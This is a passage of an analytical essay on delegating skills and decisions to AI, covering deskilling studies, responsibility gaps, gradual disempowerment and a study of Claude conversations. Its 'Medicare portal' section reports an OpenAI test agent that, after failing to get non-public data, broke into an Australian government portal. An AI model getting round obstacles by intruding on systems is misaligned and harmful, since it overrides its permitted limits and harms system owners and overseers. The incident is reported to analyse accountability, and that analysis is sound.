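Even if doctors definitely lost some unaided skill, that loss would have to be weighed against what the AI adds. Suppose doctors find adenomas in an extra 4 percent of procedures when they use AI, but miss them in an extra 6 percent when they don't. Patients as a group would then gain only if doctors used AI in more than 60 percent of procedures. Finding more polyps is also useful without necessarily being beneficial. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, another review, notes that nobody yet knows whether finding more small polyps with AI reduces deaths from cancer. Doctors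 using AI also remove 39 percent more polyps of a kind whose removal may do nothing to prevent cancer.

### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

Unlike the endoscopists, who already had a skill they could lose, schoolchildren are still learning mathematics, so a tool could leave them no better at it than when they started.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this at a high school. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large school in Turkey took part in the autumn of 2023. They had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 percent of the mathematics curriculum. Some practised without AI. Others used GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT at the time, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions meant to protect learning, such as to give hints and withhold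 answers.

According to the working paper's abstract, pupils with GPT Base did 48 percent better in practice than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor did 127 percent better. When the researchers then tested everyone without chatbots, pupils who had practised with GPT Base did 17 percent worse than those who had never had one. GPT Tutor at least partly prevented this harm, but the benefit was much smaller than one would expect from its pupils' practice scores.

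Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where Hamsa Bastani teaches, reports that pupils who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned. Asking them would therefore not have shown their actual progress. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus similarly predicts that readers will think they are wiser than they are.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three online experiments with 1,222 American adults, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each, about half the participants had a chatbot beside the problems, and the chatbot had already been given the answers. After about 10 minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems.

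| Average on the last three problems | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could meet that minimum by copying its answers. In the second experiment, everybody took a short test beforehand without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

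Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence. They suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect problems to take seconds, so working alone feels harder and they have more reason to ask for help. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can do. Another explanation is that participants resented losing the chatbot. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had less reason to keep trying than a pupil sitting an exam would. The researchers also tested people immediately afterwards, so it is unclear whether the effect would last until the next day.

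### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin studied adults learning something for their work in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

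Anthropic, which makes AI coding tools and supported the research, reports that people who used AI scored 50 percent on average, while those who wrote the code themselves scored 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without the assistant had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

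Results differed greatly between ways of using the assistant, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants who had AI into six groups.

| What participants asked the assistant to do | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Answer a few questions, then write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
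| Repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent. The other twelve averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so people who are good at learning may ask better questions. Each row also has only two to seven people, which is very few to generalise from.

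InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, collected replies to the study, including one from the writer Tom Smykowski, who argued that it shows how AI affects learning unfamiliar things, not how it affects programmers in general. That is a fair limit, and the researchers claim little more. Anthropic's earlier observational research found that AI can cut the time for some tasks by 80 percent when developers already have the relevant skills. So AI might speed up a programmer's familiar work but slow down the learning needed for later work. InfoQ also mentions a study which concluded that one way of using chatbots might not hinder students and could help them.

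A programmer who only needs her program to run may be right not to learn Trio if she will use the library once. But in this experiment, programmers who handed all the work to AI finished about five minutes faster than the average programmer without it, which is a small gain for someone who will have to repair the program next month.

People may find it hard to stick to their own decisions about when to practise. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35 percent of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions lowered this only to about 25 percent.

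### Help that supports practice

In the *Phaedrus*, after telling the story of Theuth, Socrates allows that writing is useful as a reminder to someone who already knows the subject. He says a man may store up reminders for the forgetfulness of old age. An actor uses writing this way when he learns his part and keeps the script in his pocket, rather than reading from the page.

The experiments support a similar distinction. A machine can replace practice by doing the part of the task that would have exercised the skill, as when a pupil copies its answer to a fractions problem, or it can support practice by making that part easier to start, correct or understand while the person still does it. In the second fractions experiment, 61 percent of participants with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification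 solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had never had AI. Participants had again chosen how to use the AI, so the difference in scores may not be due to how they used it.

Whether a tool replaces practice or supports it depends on the skill. A student who uses a calculator doesn't practice long division but can work through more physics problems in the same time. A teacher therefore has to decide which skill a lesson is meant to teach before deciding whether to allow calculators.

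Socrates also complained that a reader who asks a text a question always gets the same answer. A chatbot can explain the point again in different words. By his standard it ought to be a better teacher than a book, and the programmers who asked it about concepts seem to have used it as a teacher. But it will also answer questions that learners ought to answer themselves.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

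A defender of delegation can argue that Thamus was partly right that writing would weaken memory, but that the loss hardly mattered. Few people today can recite a long poem from memory, but writing has let them learn from authors who died centuries ago. Most adults with a calculator on their phone have no wish to practise long division. If every lost skill counted as a harm, almost every useful invention would be harmful.

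The lack of regret is only moderate evidence, because people may not know what they are missing. Someone who never learned to find her way without an app can't compare the two ways of seeing a city. But many people learned long division thoroughly and were glad to give it up, so the defender's conclusion is probably right in that case.

Liu and colleagues reply that fraction arithmetic may seem suited to a calculator, but children must understand fractions before they can learn algebra. This is a reason to delay using a calculator, not to avoid it for life. An accountant who learned to understand percentages at school loses little by letting software calculate them.

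Calculators are also unusually reliable, and their users can often notice a large mistake without doing the sum. A shopper can see, for example, that three loaves of bread can't cost $400. A chatbot's mistakes are less obvious, since a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one.

The defender's better argument is that people can put the effort they save into other skills. Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software let professionals move from raw calculation to finding better tax strategies. Bainbridge describes a study in which pilots using autopilot planned more during emergencies with the aircraft itself, perhaps because they no longer had to fly it by hand. But they reported planning less deeply when the problem was outside the aircraft, so saved effort doesn't automatically go into something useful. New abilities may also depend on the machine. In research that Shen and Tamkin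 cite, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but lost that ability without it, which the researchers compared to taking off an exoskeleton.

### Moral skill and human enfeeblement

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in a 2015 paper that people can lose moral skills when machines take over the situations in which they would practice them. Following Aristotle, she held that people become good at noticing what a situation requires, and at responding well, by doing it repeatedly. One of her examples is the care of sick and elderly people. A son who looks after his father learns to tell when his father wants company and when he is ashamed of needing help. If a robot does most of the caring, the son may never learn this, even if his father is clean, safe and well fed.

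Vallor did not think the loss was inevitable. A robot that does the lifting could leave an exhausted son with more patience for conversation, giving him more practice at the part of care that matters. It also isn't clear how specific moral skills are. If patience learned with children and colleagues carries over to a father, the son will have other chances to acquire it. There is much less evidence here than for skill in colonoscopy or fractions, partly because researchers have no agreed test of moral skill.

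Critch and Krueger's survey of how AI could threaten humanity's survival lists "human enfeeblement" as a hazardous social condition, alongside unsafe races to develop AI and the economic displacement of people.

A society can usually get by when most of its members lose a skill. Most people in rich countries can't grow their own food, but they eat well because others still farm. This would no longer hold if delegation to machines left no one with the skill, or too few people to teach the others in time. Bainbridge's operators could rely on what they had learned before automation, but once they retired, their successors would have no one to ask. Each person's decision to delegate might be sensible by itself, since they could assume that others would stay in practice.

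### Judging the work and choosing the ends

Better machines will probably let people safely give up more skills. But the skills of judging the machine's work and deciding what one wants seem worth keeping however good machines become.

Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz to test whether people could find errors, read code and understand the ideas behind it, because they need these abilities to check what an AI has written. The quiz left out writing code, partly because AI or a web search can easily correct small mistakes. Using AI lowered scores most on finding errors, a skill that programmers who relied on it would need to supervise it.

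Bainbridge thought that checking could become impossible. If engineers install a computer because it decides better than people do, a person who disagrees with it has little reason to trust himself. If a second machine does the checking, someone still has to notice when that machine stops working, a problem Bainbridge raised about alarms. In practice, people can judge a good deal by results. A passenger who can't fly a plane can still look up an airline's accident record. But somebody has to be able to investigate the accidents, and the passenger has to know not to rely on an advertisement instead of the record. Judging by results is also slow, so it works poorly where one mistake would be disastrous.

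Deciding what one wants takes practice too. Suppose a man lets an assistant choose his films, then his holidays, and eventually whether he accepts a job in another city. He may be pleased with the results. Von Wright would ask what the man would prefer if he knew the consequences, and a defender of delegation could say that a good enough assistant will predict this better than he can.

However, the prediction has to rest on something he values. At first the assistant can learn from choices he made without it. After some years, most of the evidence about his tastes will be his reactions to its suggestions, and if he has stopped asking himself what he wants, he won't be able to tell it that it has gone wrong. An assistant that described life in the other city and then asked what he thought would leave him better able to answer.

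## Who answers for decisions delegated to automated systems

Institutions can come to rely on machines as people do, so step 5 of the argument, that what does good now will still do good once people rely on it, has to hold for institutions too. A driver who forgets the way because she uses a navigation app harms mainly herself. But if a housing office lets a program decide who gets a flat, applicants who didn't choose the program have to live with its decisions. When it makes a mistake, they need somebody who is obliged to explain it and put it right.

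### Tasks, decisions and answering for the result

A housing officer can delegate a task, such as adding up applicants' incomes, and still choose who gets the flat. She can also delegate the decision itself by letting a program rank the applicants and offering the flat to whoever comes top. In either case she can still answer for the result if a family asks why it didn't get the flat, by looking up the case, giving reasons and correcting any mistake. She no longer answers for it if she can only tell the family that the computer ranked them eleventh.

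Delegating a decision doesn't have to reduce accountability. Ministers leave most decisions to civil servants, but parliaments still expect ministers to answer for them. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, say that accountability means somebody is responsible for a decision, is able and willing to give their reasons to people entitled to ask, and can face a sanction, even if it is only blame.

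Loi and Spielkamp call delegation to a machine ideal if everything the machine does contributes to a person's goal in the way she intended. She sets the goal and the limits, and has a reasonable guarantee that the machine only carries out her wishes. She also knows how relying on it affects her beliefs and perhaps her values. Under these conditions, she is fully responsible for what the machine does. They think this rarely happens, and describe three ways in which delegation falls short of the ideal.

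One difficulty is that responsibility is spread over many people. In one example, a personnel employee uses software that rates job applicants by scanning their CVs. She has too little training to know when it is unsuitable, and her managers encourage her to use it for everything and leave her little time for anything else. If the software treats an applicant unfairly, it is hard to say how much of the fault is hers.

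People may also accept a machine's output under pressure. A woman might use a social network because all her friends do, like the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok. The designers want to keep her on the screen for as long as possible, although she would get more out of going out with those friends. She puts up with the designers' goal because she has no equally good way to keep in touch.

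The last failure is accepting a decision out of ignorance. A man with misguided ideas about his perfect partner joins a dating app and signs a consent form he doesn't understand. As part of an experiment, the app then gives him the match it rated worst. She suits him because she is nothing like what he asked for, but he would have rejected her if he had known how the app chose her.

The app does the man good, but he has no real control over it. Loi and Spielkamp think a whole country could be in his position. They imagine a company that sells software to a government for making important decisions about citizens. Without the government's knowledge, the software follows better principles than the ones the government asked for, and the public is better off. Loi and Spielkamp call this a benign technocracy rather than self-government. They say that on one theory of democracy, citizens are entitled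 to hold officials to account whether or not this improves the results.

A reader who cares only about welfare may not be persuaded by that theory, but still has a reason to want accountability. If nobody in the government understands the software, the public benefits only by luck, because nobody will notice when the company gets a worse chief executive or when its principles no longer suit the country.

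### Matthias's responsibility gap

If a man burns down his house with an ordinary candle, people hold him responsible, but if the candle explodes, they hold the manufacturer responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, uses this example to show that responsibility normally follows control. Someone who knows how a device works can control it, and takes on responsibility by using it. He argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement:

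1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they operate, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control what they do in a particular case.
3. So it is not fair to hold anyone responsible for what these machines do in such cases.
4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

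Therefore society faces a responsibility gap, which will widen as people use more of these machines.

One of his examples is a set of lifts that learns by trial and error how people move around an office tower, so it can't avoid some mistakes. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost to his firm. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will work well in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this delay.

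The manufacturer can't predict this delay, but it can predict roughly how many delays there will be. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against error and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. But people often blame others for taking a known risk. Someone who lets a fierce dog loose in a playground is to blame when it bites a child, even if they couldn't have predicted which child it would bite.

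If the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution, blaming it would be unfair, but the delay may then be an ordinary accident. Matthias says that when a technician loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. There is a responsibility gap only if someone ought to answer for the harm, and he doesn't show that someone should for every accident involving a learning machine.

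Premise 4 is also more convincing for some of his examples than for others. A rural clinic without a pathologist has a good reason to use a machine that looks for lung cancer. But people can easily do without a robot dog that teaches itself to gallop and may knock over a child.

### Whether there is a gap

A society can decide in advance who will answer for harm. In many places, the law makes a dog's owner pay for injuries even if the owner couldn't have foreseen the bite, and it could treat the makers or owners of learning machines the same way. Victims would then be compensated, and whoever had to pay would have a reason to be careful. This doesn't refute premise 3, because someone can be required to pay without deserving blame.

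Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. He argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that people can adapt to new technology. They have adapted it before, for example by learning to hold companies responsible as well as individuals. But people's ability to extend responsibility to a new case doesn't show that doing so would be fair.

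Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, gives a reason why it might be fair to make people answer for harm that wasn't their fault. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the child's parents are entitled to ask the driver what happened and whether he took care, and that he owes them an answer. On this view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything they should have done.

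If a self-driving lorry kills someone, many people may have a duty to answer for the death, including the engineers who wrote the software, the team that tested it and the officials who approved it. Kiener concludes that there is an abundance of responsibility, not a gap, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people. This conclusion concerns the duty to answer, so it is compatible with Matthias's if nobody deserves blame. But a bereaved family may get little from it if each engineer answers only for her own small part of the software.

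The philosopher John Danaher takes a different view in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. He accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails somebody, and making them is a heavy burden. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might be glad to leave the choice to a machine. But somebody has to decide what the machine will take into account, and the family of the patient who dies may reasonably want to ask that person why.

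People can also use the responsibility gap as an excuse, because the lack of control in premise 2 often results from an earlier choice. Matthias's cases include machines that people can't supervise "for economic reasons". If a firm decides not to supervise a machine because supervision is too expensive, people can fairly hold the firm responsible for that decision.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

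People may also blame someone who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish observed that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its makers.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. American accident investigators found that Vasquez's inattention was the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

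Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had given her the kind of uneventful monitoring job that Bainbridge warned even highly motivated people do badly. A company that puts a person in charge of a machine may appear to have solved the problem of accountability when it has only decided whom people will blame.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, and asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on official documents, reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, where it read parts of program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent opened patients' records. Australia's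 deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The break-in took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the government until 10 September, 29 days later, when it emailed an address where members of the public can report security flaws. The agency that runs Medicare noticed the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard of the break-in four days later.

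Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon said that OpenAI had waited to tell people because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had learned to tell them sooner.

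This would be a responsibility gap of Matthias's kind only if it were unfair to hold anybody at OpenAI responsible. The company says it did not intend what the agent did. But it had given internet access to an agent that lacked the safeguards of its public models. It could have foreseen that such an agent might try to get round an obstacle, even if it couldn't have known which website would be affected. It could probably also have watched the agent more closely. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. This allowed it to tell the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours.

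So the Medicare case was mainly a delay, although it could easily have been worse. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the break-in might never have come to light without the company's email. If OpenAI had not chosen to report itself, somebody would still have been responsible, but no one outside the company would have known there was anything to ask about, and Parliament could not have questioned Kwon.

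If a law required companies to report such incidents, accountability would depend less on their goodwill. In October the government was considering such a law, and OpenAI said it would welcome one. The government was also considering whether the break-in had violated existing laws. Information Age later reported, using documents released on 23 November, that the case had strengthened the government's plans for an AI safety law in 2027.

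Even a company that wants to report everything first has to find out what its agents have done. The week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Its AI models were helping with the search, so the company partly depends on AI to find out what it has to answer for.

The Australian government also had something to explain, since the portal was an old system and its operators hadn't noticed the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why they hadn't. As Kiener would expect, several people had something to answer for, and Parliament still questioned OpenAI.

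### Institutions that need people less

Parliament could call OpenAI to account because Australians still run their own government and can vote it out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose this kind of power even if no AI system ever tried to seize it.

1. Replacing people with AI is useful to each company or government that does it, and those that refuse will fall behind.
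2. As the replacements add up, the economy, culture and the state will depend less on people.
3. These institutions serve people largely because they depend on them.
4. So they will have less reason to serve people, who will also have less power to change them.

Therefore people could permanently lose control of their future.

Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers receive about 60 percent of American national income and that consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI did most of the work, workers might no longer receive most of the income, and businesses would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. A government that could tax AI companies instead of workers and use machines instead of soldiers would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

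Premise 1 is plausible, because companies and governments compete, and a decision that is useful to each can still harm them all. But the premise applies only where a company does better without people. Demirer and colleagues found that AI multiplied the amount of code programmers wrote but not the amount of software they released, because people still had to review and test it. A company that removed those people might lose customers to a more careful rival. A law that made companies pay for their systems' mistakes would also make supervision more profitable.

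Premise 2 depends on how far AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while machines still needed people to check and repair them, institutions would still need people. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their argument doesn't require a sudden leap, and that companies may stop training people for work they expect AI to take over. Even so, slow progress would have to continue for a long time before people became unnecessary in nearly every job.

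Kulveit and colleagues support premise 3 partly with the example of "rentier states", governments that fund themselves with income such as oil revenue and so need little tax from their citizens. They can use this money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that relying more on oil and minerals had not generally made governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil had hindered democracy since the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income from foreign companies.

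Pensioners are a better counterexample. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, but many democracies treat them generously because they vote. So a vote can protect people whom the state doesn't otherwise need. Kulveit and colleagues might reply that pensioners have children who work, and that a vote protects them only if officials and soldiers respect the result. Officials and soldiers can now refuse an illegal order, but if machines replaced them, whoever controlled the machines could ignore an election more easily.

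The example of pensioners therefore weakens premise 3 but doesn't refute it. It suggests that workers could keep much of their influence after losing their jobs, as long as people they could trust still counted the votes and commanded the police. Governments would then have more reason to be careful about automating the police than about automating accounting.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

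Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice they were losing influence and stop it, partly because companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about whether people notice a loss of control in their own lives. The researchers used software that protects users' privacy to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude.

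Sharma and colleagues say that a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill isn't disempowerment by itself, so somebody who uses GPS and can't navigate by the stars is no less empowered. Suppose a woman cares about a forest but has no time to write to the council, and asks an AI to do it. If the letter misstates her position, her action no longer fits her values, even though she is still able to write a better one.

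The researchers mostly measured whether a conversation *could* disempower someone, because they usually couldn't see what the person did next. The most common severe problem was the risk of distorting a user's beliefs about reality, which occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 of those studied. Problems were more common when people asked about relationships or health. Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and seemed to send them almost unchanged. A few, including one who wrote "it wasn't me", regretted it.

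Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' doubt that people will notice, since someone who likes what a system is doing to her has no obvious reason to resist it. But as Sharma and colleagues say, it may also show that people really want to defer to someone else. For example, a person who hates arguments might still be glad a year later that she let a chatbot write to her landlord.

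The study is weaker evidence about society as a whole, and it doesn't directly examine whether governments need taxpayers. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection, since people may have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams work faster but their work no longer expresses their members' values, more of the work that shapes society might express no one's values. This could happen, but severe problems in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations don't show that it is happening on a large scale.

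Moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes only from conversations on which users sent feedback, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the study, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and other co-authors work for Anthropic, so it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the study with other companies' models.

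### What it costs to take a power back

Delegation is less dangerous if people can reverse it. The Medicare agency could take its statistics portal offline within hours of confirming the flaw because the users were mostly researchers, who could wait. It couldn't have done the same with the system that pays patients' claims.

Reversing a decision can also become more expensive over time. Suppose a city replaces 40 housing officers, who cost $2.4 million a year, with software that costs $400,000. The city saves $2 million a year, but the software's mistakes do $2.3 million more harm to applicants each year than the officers' did. If the city discovers this while it still has the officers, it should go back to them, because the harm is greater than the saving.

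Suppose instead that the city discovers the harm ten years later, when the officers have left. Hiring and training new ones would cost $6 million, or $600,000 a year over the following ten years. The city would also lose $2 million a year by giving up the software. Going back would therefore cost $2.6 million a year and prevent only $2.3 million of harm a year. Even though the software is no better than before, the city would now have good reason to keep a system that it should have rejected at the start.

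The city could limit this problem by keeping five officers to decide some cases by hand, at a cost of $300,000 a year. These officers could train others if the city wanted to return to deciding cases by hand. The city could also discover the harm sooner by comparing their decisions with the software's. Loi and Spielkamp found that official guidelines on AI recommend related precautions, such as having a backup plan and making sure that the public administration, not just a supplier, controls important data and software.

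Competition makes such precautions hard to keep up. Kulveit and colleagues point out that limits on AI usually mean giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more reason people have to evade the limits. A city that keeps five officers it seldom needs will be tempted to dismiss them in the next budget crisis. A country that keeps people in charge of its factories or its army may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits as stopgaps unless countries agree on them.

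The people who want to reverse a decision must also have the power to do so. A society could give up its later choices as completely as Mill's man who sells himself into slavery, without ever formally agreeing to it. If the housing software turns out badly, voters can elect a council that will pay to replace it. But if a government had automated its police and army, and no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes, the citizens could regain power only if those who controlled the machines agreed to give it up.
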